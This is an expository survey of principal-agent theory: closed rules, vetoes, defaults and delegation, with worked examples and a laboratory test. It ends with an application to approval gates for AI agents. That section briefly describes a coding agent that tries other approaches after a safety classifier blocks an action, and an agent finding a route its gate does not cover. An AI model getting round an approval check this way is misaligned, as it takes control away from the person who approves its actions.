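In 1883, the United States House of Representatives made it much easier to stop its members from amending bills. A simple majority could now adopt a special order for a single bill, and some of these orders banned amendments entirely. This is puzzling because the majority was limiting its own power. A member who dislikes a bill would normally rather amend it than choose between the bill and the status quo.

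Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that the majority can gain from this. They compare the closed rule with an open rule, under which the chamber may amend freely. Their argument has several steps:

1. Members do not know exactly what a law will do. In the model, the outcome is the policy plus an unknown number, which plays the role of the state. Both the chamber and the committee dislike this uncertainty.
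2. The committee can learn the number, but only at a cost to itself. The chamber can see whether the committee has investigated but not what it found.
3. Under the open rule, a biased committee has to be vague, for the reasons that apply to any cheap talk.
4. Under the open rule, the chamber also adjusts every bill so that the outcome is what it wants on average. The committee gains from its research only because there is less uncertainty, and it often decides that the research is not worth the cost.
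5. Under the closed rule, the committee gets its own ideal in many states. It can then reveal those states, and it has more reason to investigate.
6. The chamber pays for this with outcomes tilted towards the committee. If the bias is small, the extra information is worth more.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the default is 0.5. Without research, the chamber's expected loss is 0.0833 under either rule. If the committee investigates, the loss falls to 0.0308 under the open rule and 0.0153 under the closed rule. Of the closed-rule loss, 0.01 comes from the tilt and only 0.0053 from the remaining uncertainty.

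The information is also worth more to the committee if the chamber cannot amend. In the same units, its value is 0.088 under this closed rule and 0.0525 if the chamber can amend. If doing the research lowers the committee's payoff by 0.07, the committee does it only under the closed rule, so the chamber loses 0.0153 under that rule and 0.0833 if it can amend.

By Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, the chamber does at least as well with the closed rule whenever the bias is below about 0.16, however much the research costs. Between about 0.16 and 0.20, the closed rule helps only if the committee would not do the research without it. Above 0.20, the chamber should keep its right to amend. An extreme committee may do too much research under a closed rule, because it gains partly by getting outcomes that are better for itself and worse for the chamber.

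The argument also requires the chamber to keep its promise. Suppose the committee proposes 0.3 and the chamber infers that the state is 0.2. The chamber would then want to change the bill to 0.2, and a committee that expected this would return to vague proposals. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the House made its promise more credible by giving the Speaker and the Rules Committee control of procedure. However, Hirsch and Shotts (2012), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, note that Congress usually sets the rule after the committee has written its bill. A committee deciding whether to investigate therefore has no guarantee that its bill will be safe from amendment.

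### The dispute over which equilibrium to expect

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found that the closed rule can convey more than Gilligan and Krehbiel thought. The two pairs of authors study different equilibria of the same model. With a default of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, they agree about states below 0.4 and above 0.8, where the committee proposes its ideal and the chamber accepts. They differ about the states in between:

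| State | Outcome in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | Outcome in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 (the default) | 0.5 (the default) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 (the default) | 0.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chamber's expected loss | 0.0153 | 0.0113 |

The difference comes from how the chamber interprets a bill of 0.7. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the chamber assumes the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it prefers the default and refuses. In Krishna and Morgan's, the chamber assumes the state is between 0.5 and 0.7. The bill and the default are then equally far from the state it expects, and it accepts. Each belief is correct given how the committee behaves in that equilibrium.

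Krishna and Morgan conclude that if the chamber and the committee can coordinate on the second equilibrium, the gain in information under the closed rule outweighs the tilt however far apart the two sides are, provided that everyone with the information has the same bias. Lubensky and Schmidbauer later proved that when the default is in the middle of the range, no equilibrium under the closed rule is more informative than this one.

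Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium is simpler, which may matter more to real legislators. The committee either gets its ideal policy, loses to the default, or proposes a single compromise. In the other equilibrium, the chamber must accept two compromises and interpret each one correctly. Theorists have also argued about how a legislature should react to unexpected proposals, and both sides have equilibria that meet the usual requirements.

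### When information fits only one bill

Another objection is to what Gilligan and Krehbiel's model assumes the committee learns, rather than to the equilibrium. In the model, the chamber can work out the effect of every possible policy from a single number. Hirsch and Shotts give the example of the American defence budget during the Cold War. Hawks wanted military superiority over the Soviet Union and doves wanted parity, but both needed to know how strong the Soviets were. Doves who learned this from a hawkish committee could use it to write a smaller budget.

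Other expertise is useful for only one policy. In 2009, a Senate committee worked out how to design an effective public health insurance plan, which was of no use to a senator who wanted a reform without one. A shopping agent can have both kinds of knowledge. Knowing how powerful a laptop its user needs helps it assess every model, but a discount it has found on one model is worth nothing if she buys another.

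Hirsch and Shotts represent this kind of expertise as quality, which everybody values and can see. For example, suppose the chamber's ideal is 0, the committee's ideal is 10 and the default is 6. Each side's payoff is the bill's quality minus the squared distance between the bill and that side's ideal. Work on a bill raises its quality from 0 to 64.

Under a closed rule, a committee that does no work is left with a policy at 6, fairly close to what it wants. If it does the work, it can pass a bill at 10, which raises its payoff by 80. Under an open rule, a committee that does no work gets a policy at 0, because the chamber writes the bill itself. If it does the work, it can pass a bill at 8, because the chamber would lose all the added quality if it moved the bill. This raises the committee's payoff by 160.

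A committee facing a cost of 100 would therefore do the work only under the open rule. The chamber also does better under the open rule, with a payoff of 0 rather than −36. In the full model, where the committee is unsure how good its bill will be, the chamber never gains from a closed rule if quality is tied to one policy.

If the chamber could transfer the added quality to its own bill, it would keep the 64 units and move the policy back to 0. The committee's payoff would then rise by only 64 under the open rule, less than under the closed rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel study this case, and Hirsch and Shotts agree that banning amendments can encourage research here.

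Their objection applies to the part of the argument about gathering information. Their model has no private information, so it does not show whether a committee that already knows the state would reveal more under a veto. The answer depends on which equilibrium people actually play.

### A laboratory test

*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) compared the two rules in an experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Most of the 320 students in the main sessions played in groups of three. Two members of each group saw a number drawn at random between 0 and 100. The third, the principal, did not see the number but wanted an action as close to it as possible. One informed member wanted a higher action than the principal did, and the other wanted a lower one. This bias was 10 points in some sessions and 20 in others.

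Under the open rule, both informed members sent a recommendation and the principal chose any action from 0 to 100. Under the closed rule, the member who wanted a higher action made a proposal, and the principal could accept it or take a default of 50. The other informed member could only send advice. Participants kept their roles for 30 rounds but changed groups.

A second informed member changes the theory because the principal can compare what the two tell her. In a later paper, Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that if two recommendations conflict, she ignores both and chooses 50. Krishna and Morgan showed that she could instead respond to conflicts in a way that makes lying pointless, so both members tell her the truth under the open rule. The table gives the principal's expected loss in squared points, which would be 833 if she ignored everyone and always chose 50.

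| Bias | Rule | Gilligan and Krehbiel predict | Krishna and Morgan predict | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Open | 53 | 0 | 94 |
| 10 | Closed | 73 | 13 | 131 |
| 20 | Open | 427 | 0 | 307 |
| 20 | Closed | 187 | 107 | 368 |

Principals learned a lot under both rules, but less when the bias was larger. The open-rule result contradicts Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, in which the principal learns everything at either level of bias. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria describe behaviour better.

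However, the closed rule did not make proposals more informative. When the bias was 10, the variance of the gap between the action and the state, which measures lost information, was 87 under the closed rule and 93 under the open rule. When the bias was 20, it was 326 under the closed rule and 301 under the open rule. Neither difference was statistically significant. The closed rule did tilt outcomes towards the proposer, and principals lost by it, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. Their loss from the tilt was about 43 at either bias, compared with 1 and 7 under the open rule.

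The comparison of total losses is weaker. Principals did better under the open rule when the bias was 10, but the result was only marginally significant, and when the bias was 20 the difference could have been chance. Each combination of rule and bias had only four sessions. The result also depended on what the adviser who could not propose was allowed to say under the closed rule. In further sessions, this adviser could name a range instead of a single number, and the principals' average loss with a bias of 10 fell from 131 to 75, below the 94 under the open rule.

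Principals used the veto much as they should in theory. Proposers asked for their own ideal in 70 percent of rounds when the bias was 10. A principal who knew this could subtract 10 from a proposal to estimate the state. For a proposal of 45, the estimate was 35, so accepting was better than the default of 50; for a proposal of 55, it was 45, so the default was better. Principals accepted almost every proposal below 50 and refused more than half of those between 50 and 70.

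Under the open rule, conflicting advice seems to have confused the principals. The two recommendations differed by an average of 48 points when the bias was 10 and 75 points when it was 20. Faced with this disagreement, some principals gave up and chose 50. Having two informed members was not significantly better than having one.

Eighty of the students played the open rule with a single adviser, which is pure advice. Theory predicts that the principal loses at least 308 when the bias is 10, because the adviser has to be vague. Principals lost only 134, since advisers revealed more than predicted and principals tended to follow their advice. This loss is between the 113 and 153 that the two equilibria predict for a single proposer facing a veto. If people are this forthcoming when the principal is free to choose, she has less reason to give up the right to amend. Battaglini and colleagues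 did not run the closed rule with a single informed member, so it is unclear whether he would also reveal more than predicted when facing a veto.

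## The default: what happens after a refusal

A principal with a bad default has to accept even poor proposals, as Oregon's voters did. But she can sometimes choose the default herself, as Congress does when it sets in a spending law how much an agency gets without further approval. Mylovanov's veto-power principle holds that, with the right default, a veto gives the principal the best outcome she could get from constrained delegation.

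This is surprising because constrained delegation depends on a promise from the principal, and a principal with a veto makes none. With the right default, she isn't tempted to refuse, so she doesn't need to make the promise.

Mylovanov credits Holmström with the observation that, without payments, no other procedure can beat constrained delegation. Under any procedure, the agent will work out which outcomes he can bring about and aim for the one he likes best, so the principal could do just as well by letting him choose directly from those outcomes.

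### The best limit

In the standard model, the best delegation set is everything up to 1 − b. Suppose the principal allows everything up to some limit c. The agent takes his ideal, ω + b, until it reaches c in state c − b, and takes c in every higher state. The principal wants c to match the average of the states in which the agent takes it. Those states run from c − b to 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. When b is 0.1, the limit is 0.9.

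The principal gains nothing by banning actions below the limit. A gap in the delegation set would leave the average action the same but make the outcome less predictable. Banning everything between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, would add 0.0007 to each party's expected loss.

### Setting the default at the limit

Now suppose the principal makes no promise but sets the default at 0.9. In equilibrium, the agent proposes his ideal in every state up to 0.8, or 1 − 2b, and proposes 0.9 in higher states. (Mylovanov's working paper prints 1 − b as the border, which is a slip, since an agent in that state wants 1.)

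The principal accepts every proposal below 0.9. If the agent proposes 0.4, she infers that the state is 0.3. The proposal is then 0.1 above her ideal and the default is 0.6 above it, so she accepts. In general, a proposal p is b above her ideal and the default is 1 − p above it, so she accepts whenever p is below 1 − b.

She refuses any proposal above 0.9, even if she takes it at face value. She would infer a state of 0.9 from a proposal of 1, and the default is exactly right for that state. She would infer a state of 0.85 from a proposal of 0.95, and the default is then 0.05 too high while the proposal is 0.1 too high. The agent therefore cannot get more than 0.9 and has no reason to propose more.

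Her expected loss has two parts:

- In states from 0 to 1 − 2b, the action is always b too high. This contributes b²(1 − 2b).
- In states from 1 − 2b to 1, the action is 1 − b. The gap between it and her ideal runs evenly from b to −b, so its average square is b²/3. These states have a total length of 2b, so they contribute 2b³/3.

The sum is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087 when b is 0.1.

### Why the default lies on the agent's side

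A low default may not be safest for a principal whose agent wants too much, because it tempts her to refuse, which leads him to make vague proposals. When the default is higher than anything he proposes, each proposal lies between her ideal and the default, so refusing can only make her worse off.

The default also has to stop the agent from asking for too much. If it were 0.95, an agent who wanted 0.95 could get it by provoking a refusal. The best default is therefore high enough that the principal never prefers it to an ordinary proposal, and no higher than the most she wants the agent to have.

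The table gives her expected loss when b is 0.1. It uses the most informative equilibrium for a default of 0 and Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for a default of 0.5.

| Default | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0113 |
| 0.85 | 0.0090 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.95 | 0.0089 |
| 1.1 | 0.0100 |

Only a default of exactly 1 − b reproduces the best delegation set, but a default close to that raises the principal's expected loss only slightly, so she doesn't need to know the bias b precisely. The choice of default matters more when the bias is large. If b is 0.3, the best default is 0.7 and her expected loss is 0.054. With a default of 0, her expected loss is 0.108 in the equilibrium of the same form as before.

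The formula also implies that the default should be more extreme when the agent is more trustworthy. As b shrinks, the default, 1 − b, moves towards the top of the range, because the principal has less reason to limit what the agent can do.

### An agent more moderate than the principal

Mylovanov's argument covers any delegation set, including one with gaps, provided that the agent's bias is always in the same direction. If he always wants a higher action than the principal does, she sets the default at the highest action in the set. A proposal above her ideal is closer to that ideal than the default is. If the proposal is below her ideal, the agent chose it over the default despite his upward bias, so she must prefer it too. The principle also holds for an agent who exaggerates, wanting a lower action than she does in low states and a higher one in high states.

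His counterexample has an agent who is more moderate than the principal. The agent's ideal is ω/2 + 1/4, which is always halfway between her ideal and 1/2. Suppose the delegation set runs from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent who could choose freely from it would take his ideal in states between 1/6 and 5/6, and the nearest end of the set otherwise. Mylovanov argues that no default reproduces this:

- If the default is 2/3, the agent proposes 0.65 in state 0.8. She can tell that she wants 0.8, so she refuses in order to get 2/3.
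- A default of 1/3 fails in the same way in low states.
- A default of 1/2 never tempts her to refuse, because his ideal is always closer to hers. But in state 0 he can then propose 1/4 instead of 1/3, and she will accept that as well. He gets his ideal in every state.

The last case depends on how the principal interprets an unexpected proposal. If she inferred from a proposal of 1/4 that the state was 1/2, she would refuse it, and a default of 1/2 would reproduce the delegation set after all. Mylovanov overlooks this possibility, which his definition of equilibrium allows. But the inference is not sensible, because an agent in state 1/2 already agrees with her and has no reason to propose 1/4.

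The principal would never want this delegation set anyway, because her expected loss is 0.028 with it and 0.021 if the agent always gets his ideal. Mylovanov notes that full delegation is the best she can do here. A default of 1/2 achieves full delegation. In the 2008 published version, Mylovanov states the principle only for optimal outcomes.

### More freedom after a refusal

Mylovanov proves that the principal does worse if she can choose among several actions after refusing. To get the best outcome, she must give up every action that the agent might propose except the highest.

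Suppose b is 0.1 and, after refusing, the principal can choose either 0.9 or 0.5. When the agent proposes 0.6, she now refuses and takes 0.5, her ideal, so he stops proposing 0.6. In the new equilibrium, he proposes 0.7 in all states from 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.9 in every higher state. The extra option raises her expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0100 and his from 0.0027 to 0.0040, even though each use of it would help her.

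The principal may still gain by giving up some of her freedom rather than none. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who can rule out some of her own options in advance but can't promise how she will choose among the rest. In their example, a university could offer a candidate more money without tenure, or postpone the decision, but it commits to either promoting or dismissing him at the end of a trial period. It can still overrule the department's recommendation, but only by choosing the other of those two options.

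When b is 0.1, the principal does best by their formula to keep five actions: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the agent recommends 0.5, she infers a state between 0.3 and 0.5. She would prefer 0.4 but has ruled it out, and 0.3 is no better than 0.5, so she follows the recommendation. Each action she keeps is higher, on average, than the one she would want when he recommends it, which makes him more willing to tell the truth. Her expected loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.0308 when she rules nothing out and he gives pure advice.

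Keeping more options does not always help the principal. If the agent's bias falls just below 0.1, she can credibly keep a sixth action, but she has to move the other five to make room for it, and the agent almost never recommends the lowest action. Kolotilin and colleagues show that she does better with five.

### What the principle takes for granted

The principal often cannot set the default that Mylovanov recommends, just as a patient cannot choose what happens if she refuses surgery. In the laptop case, a user who turned down her dot's suggestion would have to receive a machine near the top of the range.

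A principal who can choose the default must also be unable to change it later. After a proposal of 0.6, she knows that the state is 0.5. If she could refuse and then do 0.5 instead of the default of 0.9, she would, and the agent would go back to giving vague advice. Kolotilin and colleagues consider a related worry, that the two parties might agree on a different action after the agent has spoken. They find this less damaging than it sounds, because both parties would have to prefer the change, and the principal, who still doesn't know the exact state, can't tell which change to suggest.

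A default is at least easy to specify, whereas constrained delegation requires a full list of permitted actions, and an outsider may not know what is on it. Mylovanov cites the 1982 United States Supreme Court case *ASME v. Hydrolevel*. A member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, and the company went out of business. The court held the society liable because the member had appeared to act on its authority. Afterwards, the society required someone who had not helped prepare an opinion to review and approve it. An outsider can mistake an agent's forbidden action for an authorised one, but a proposal has no effect until the principal accepts it.

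The more serious problem is that the principal and agent might play a different equilibrium. With a default of 0.9, the principal could also refuse everything, believing that any proposal comes from state 0.9. The agent would then have no reason to propose anything, and the principal would always get 0.9. Her expected loss would be 0.243, almost three times what it would be if she picked 0.5 without consulting anyone. The same happens if she refuses out of habit or doesn't read the proposals. An extreme default is therefore best only for a principal who accepts the proposals she should. Constrained delegation avoids this risk because the agent chooses directly from the list.

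Mylovanov thinks parties can often coordinate in practice. He mentions that Congress and NASA have written down how they expect NASA to carry out the law that funds it. That probably works best between parties who deal with each other for years.

### Agents who always want the same thing

In the standard model, the agent wants a higher action when the state is higher, so he and the principal partly agree. But a salesperson on commission may want to sell the most expensive product whatever the customer needs. His choice from a fixed list of permitted products then reveals nothing about what he knows, because he always picks the same one.

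Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that the principal can still learn from such an agent if she sometimes refuses at random. In their example, an adviser can propose a mild or an aggressive policy. Exactly one is suitable, with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. The principal gets 1 from a suitable policy, −3 from an unsuitable one, and 0 from the default. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one, and 0 from the default, whichever policy is suitable.

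If she accepts everything, he always proposes the aggressive policy and she gets −1 on average. Without his information, she does best by refusing everything. She can instead commit to accepting the mild policy every time and the aggressive policy half the time. He then expects 1 from either proposal, so he is willing to propose whichever is suitable. She gets 1 when the mild policy is suitable and an average of 1/2 when the aggressive one is, or 3/4 overall. Hu and Lei find that no other rule gives her more.

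To keep him honest, she has to refuse half of the aggressive proposals even though she knows that every one of them is suitable. If he expected her to accept them all, he would always propose the aggressive policy. This is why Mylovanov's principle does not extend to procedures that involve chance. A principal who is not bound by a promise would pick the better option instead of tossing a coin.

The rule also depends on her knowing exactly what the adviser wants. If the aggressive policy were worth 2.1 to him, he would propose it in both states, and she would get −0.5 on average. If it were worth 1.9, he would always propose the mild policy, and she would get −1. She can't solve this by giving him a clear reason to prefer one proposal, because he would then make that proposal in both states.

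When there is a range of possible actions, the best rule accepts small proposals and refuses larger ones with a probability that rises with their size. Refusal works as a punishment, so it has to be bad for the agent without hurting the principal too much. The default in this model gives the principal the same payoff in every state. That fits a customer who refuses to buy and keeps her money, however well the products would have suited her. It fits less well when refusing is risky, for instance if the agent has proposed an urgent security fix.

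### When a user refuses an AI agent's action

What happens after a refusal depends on the AI agent product, and most users don't choose a default in Mylovanov's sense.

Often nothing happens after a refusal. OpenAI explains that an agent built with its software may decide that an action such as cancelling an order is necessary, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. A sample program in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits for approval before deleting test data from a company's live database, and cancels the deletion if the person refuses.

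This resembles the veto with a default of 0 for an agent that leans towards doing too much, so small proposals should be vague and large ones informative. But if the agent leans towards doing too little, the default lies in the direction it leans. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, a default of 0 gives the principal an expected loss of 0.0093, close to the best possible 0.0087.

In other products, the agent tries another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a coding agent setting in which a second AI model (a classifier) checks actions before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a different approach, and the user sees a prompt only if Claude keeps attempting blocked actions. The closest formal model is the repeated bargaining of Ali and colleagues, in which the agent learns about the principal from each refusal, but there the principal can also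 refuse every later proposal. If a coding agent finds a route that its gate doesn't cover, the agent has in effect chosen the default itself, and the approver doesn't know what she will get by refusing.

A user who refuses a plan in Claude Code has more control. According to Anthropic, she can tell Claude what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before Claude starts. Since she can amend the plan, it works as pure advice.

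The principal may also have a fallback of her own. Someone who refuses the flight an agent proposes can stay at home or book a different one herself. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* considers such a second default when only the principal knows what she wants. If the agent was already offering her everything between the original default and its own ideal, a second default within that range changes nothing, because she could already choose it. This differs from Mylovanov's result, in which an extra option does harm because the principal uses it to exploit what the agent has told her.

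The model has no separate outcome for a principal who never answers, but a product needs one. Jules, a coding agent from Google, writes a plan and asks the user to approve it before it starts work. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself on a timer. This is full delegation for a user who has left, because silence counts as consent, as it does under the British negative procedure.

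Other developers treat silence as a refusal. Temporal's sample program stops waiting for a response after five minutes by default. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action, if no reviewer responds in time. Claude Code also denies an action when its automated check returns no verdict.

In the standard model with a bias of 0.1, an absent principal loses 0.01 if the agent goes ahead and 0.333 if the default is 0. Automatic approval is much better for her in this case because the agent knows what the principal wants and is only slightly biased. The model also assumes that doing too much is no worse than doing too little by the same amount. That may be roughly true of starting to write code from a plan, but it is not true of deleting a live database, so it makes sense for silence to have different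 consequences at the two kinds of gate.

Obvious, whose agent works through plans step by step, lets the user choose what happens if she doesn't answer. She can mark steps where the agent must stop and ask, and set a time limit for her answer. If she misses the limit, the agent follows the instruction she gave when she approved the plan. This comes closest to Mylovanov's principal, who chooses the default before she hears a proposal, except that the user's choice applies when she fails to answer, not when she refuses.

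## Veto compared with pure advice and full delegation

A principal who can choose how to divide a decision has to compare her expected loss under each arrangement. The table gives this loss in the standard model for an agent with a small bias (0.1) and one with a large bias (0.3). For the small bias, it also splits the loss into tilt (the square of the average gap between the action and her ideal) and vagueness (the variance of that gap).

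| Arrangement | Tilt (b = 0.1) | Vagueness (b = 0.1) | Expected loss (b = 0.1) | Expected loss (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Pure advice | 0 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Full delegation | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Veto, default 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0007 | 0.0107 | 0.1080 |
| Veto, default 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0013 | 0.0113 | 0.0687 |
| Veto, default 1 − b | 0.0064 | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

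A principal with no information picks 0.5. The state can be up to 0.5 away in either direction, and the average squared gap is 1/12, or 0.0833. In general, if she knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L and picks the middle, she loses L²/12 on average.

The same rule gives the figure for pure advice. When b is 0.1, the agent can send two messages, which divide the states into intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. The principal's average loss is 0.0075 in the first interval and 0.0408 in the second. Weighted by the lengths of the intervals, her overall average loss is 0.0308. It would be only 0.0208 if the intervals were equal, but the agent's bias makes them unequal, which adds 0.0100. When b is 0.3, she should not believe anything the agent tells her, so advice has no value.

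Under full delegation, every action is b too high, so the principal loses b². This assumes that the agent can choose actions up to 1 + b. If 1 is the most powerful laptop on sale, the agent cannot go higher, and the principal's loss falls to 0.0093 for the small bias and 0.0720 for the large one. Delegating even to the heavily biased agent would then be better for her than picking 0.5 herself.

With a default of 0, the agent's low proposals are vague and the average action is still b too high, so the principal's loss is slightly larger under a veto than under full delegation. With a default of 1 − b, the agent cannot get the highest actions. This reduces the loss from the agent's upward bias by more than it increases the loss from vagueness. The best default keeps the principal's loss to 0.0540 even when b is 0.3 and she could learn nothing from advice.

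For the small bias, the choice of default changes the principal's loss by at most 0.0026, while her loss under pure advice is about 0.02 higher than under any of the vetoes. So giving up her freedom to choose any action affects her loss much more than whether she keeps a veto. The agent also does better when she gives up that freedom, since his expected loss is 0.0408 under pure advice and zero under full delegation. For the large bias, the default matters a great deal, and with a default of 0 she would do better to ignore the agent and pick 0.5.

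All the veto figures assume that she examines every proposal at no cost.

### Why giving up control can pay

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal prefers full delegation to pure advice as long as the agent's bias is not too large relative to her uncertainty. She is better off accepting a small, predictable bias in the decision than relying on vague advice from an agent who expects her to correct for that bias.

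In the standard model, this follows from the formula for her loss when the agent can send N messages:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the principal's loss if the N intervals were equal. The second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With two messages, the second term is b², which equals her entire loss under full delegation, and with more messages it is larger. Full delegation is therefore better for her than advice whenever advice conveys any information.

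Full delegation has the greatest advantage over advice when the two parties nearly agree. If the bias b is 0.01, the agent can send seven different messages, and the principal loses 0.0033 by relying on advice. Under full delegation she loses 0.0001, about a thirtieth of that. Halving a small bias roughly halves her loss from advice but cuts her loss from full delegation to a quarter.

The principal's uncertainty determines how much the agent's information is worth. Suppose a user knows that the right laptop is between 0.4 and 0.6. Her expected loss is 0.0033 if she picks 0.5 and 0.0100 if she delegates to an agent with a bias of 0.1, so she should choose for herself. In this model, full delegation beats deciding alone when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the state. The standard deviation is 0.289 when she knows nothing and 0.058 once she has narrowed the range.

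The figures for advice also depend on the parties settling on the most informative equilibrium rather than one in which the principal ignores the agent. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), which studies an agent who must also gather the information, notes that full delegation avoids this risk because it has only one equilibrium. The risk remains with a veto, because the principal may refuse everything.

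Experiments give some reason to doubt that advice is as poor as the theory predicts. In Battaglini and colleagues' sessions with a single adviser, principals lost 134 squared points, less than half the predicted loss. Under full delegation they would have lost at most 100, so delegation would still have been better, but by much less than Dessein's argument implies.

### When keeping a veto hurts

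Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Although she can always accept, the agent anticipates refusals and changes his proposals to avoid them. In the standard model with a default of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, his proposals are vague in states from 0.4 to 0.8, and the average action is no closer to what she wants.

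Mylovanov restates the condition for a principal with a fixed default. Full delegation is better if the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1. Above that threshold, the veto is better if the principal is not too risk-averse. For a default of 0.5, the threshold is 1/6.

When b is 0.3, well above that threshold, there is an equilibrium in which the agent proposes his ideal action in states up to 0.2, leaves the default in place between 0.2 and 0.4, and proposes 0.9 in every higher state. Under full delegation, he would take actions as high as 1.3. The veto stops him from going above 0.9, and the principal's loss falls from 0.0900 to 0.0687.

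When the bias is 0.2, whether the principal prefers the veto or full delegation depends on her attitude to risk. If her loss is the squared distance from her ideal, she loses 0.0483 with the veto, in the most informative equilibrium, and 0.0400 with full delegation. If her loss were the plain distance, she would lose 0.195 with the veto and 0.200 with full delegation. The veto brings the outcome slightly closer to her ideal on average, but it also makes large misses more common.

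For a default in the middle of the range, Dessein used Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium. Lubensky and Schmidbauer later proved that no other equilibrium is more informative, which strengthens his result. But they also note that another equilibrium with the same default leaves the principal exactly as well off as full delegation does. With a default of 0 and a bias of 0.1, the equilibrium that pools the highest states leaves the principal better off than full delegation does. Dessein's ranking therefore depends partly on which equilibrium the parties play.

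### When a veto deters bad projects

Marino (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In his model, the agent learns how good an investment is and proposes its size. A veto beats full delegation, however small the agent's bias, if it makes the agent drop low-quality projects that he would otherwise carry out and if such projects are common enough.

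Lubensky and Schmidbauer mention a mechanic who would like to sell a small service even when he finds nothing wrong with a car. The owner can refuse, in which case she gets no repairs. Suppose the mechanic's bias is 0.1 and the default is 0. If the owner let him do whatever he liked, every job would be 0.1 too big, and a car that needed nothing would get a job of 0.1. If she can refuse, the standard model has this equilibrium:

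| Work the car needs | Mechanic proposes | Owner's average loss with a veto | Owner's loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | nothing | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0433 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 to 1 | the work needed plus 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The owner refuses small jobs because she suspects that if she approved them, the mechanic would propose them even for cars that are fine. This protects her if her car is sound, but if it needs a modest repair, she pays for a bigger one than she needs because the mechanic can't get approval for the right one.

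If every state is equally likely, her average loss is 0.0160 under the veto and 0.0100 under full delegation. The veto becomes better once more than about 53 percent of cars need less than 0.1 of work, if the rest are still spread evenly over the higher states. This is Marino's condition that bad projects be common enough.

Mylovanov attributes the disagreement between Dessein and Marino to the default. In the standard model, a veto beats full delegation for any default from 1 − b up to, but not including, 1 + b, no matter how risk-averse the principal is. Dessein took the default as given, but a principal who could choose it would never need full delegation.

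Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that the distribution of states matters more. With a default of 0.5, Dessein's result holds if all states are equally likely. If the agent's bias is 0.1, the veto does better than full delegation in states from 0.4 to 0.5, because the agent leaves the default in place instead of pushing the action higher. These states have a combined probability of 10 percent when all states are equally likely. If that probability rose above 25 percent and the probabilities of the other states shrank in proportion, the veto would do better overall. The agent would behave as before, because his choice in each state does not depend on how likely that state is. The principal would still accept the same proposals, because she would infer the same thing about the state from each one.

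Their explanation fits Marino's case better. His default is low, and in the standard model a low default makes the veto slightly worse than full delegation in the most informative equilibrium. The veto is better only if the states in which it deters the agent are likely enough. A principal deciding whether to keep a veto would therefore benefit from knowing how often the agent would do something she would rather he not do at all.

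### Yes-or-no projects

Many decisions have only two possible outcomes, such as whether a bank approves a loan or an editor accepts a paper. For such decisions, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject?* that pure advice gives the same result as full delegation when the advice is informative, and a better result when it is not.

Suppose 40 percent of loan applications are good. A good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one costs it 1, so a bank with no further information would refuse them all. A loan officer sees a score between 0 and 1 for each application. Good applications tend to score higher, and a good one is s/(1 − s) times as likely as a bad one to get a score of s. The bank wants to approve scores above 0.6. The officer shares the bank's gains and losses but also gets a bonus of 0.5 for each good loan, so he would approve scores above 0.5.

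If the bank lets him decide, it earns 0.15 per application on average. It would earn 0.16 if it could see the scores. If he can only recommend, he recommends every application with a score above 0.5, and two thirds of these are good. The bank would turn down an application with a score of 0.55 if it knew the score, but it hears only "approve" and does better to follow the recommendation, so it earns 0.15 again.

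In the standard model of advice, the agent is vague because the principal would use his message to shift the action towards her own ideal. A bank that can only approve or refuse a loan can't make such a shift, so it either follows the loan officer's advice or ignores it. A veto gives the same result as advice here, because a principal with only two options has nothing to amend.

If the bonus is much larger, say 8, the officer wants to approve every application that scores above about 0.14. Full delegation would then lose the bank 0.05 per application, while under pure advice or a veto the bank refuses every application and loses nothing. In this example, the right to refuse benefits the bank only when the bonus exceeds 5.

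In *Communication and Binary Decisions*, Malavolti, Loss and Vergé study experts without a systematic bias and reach a similar conclusion. If there is an equilibrium in which the expert effectively decides, no other equilibrium is better for both parties.

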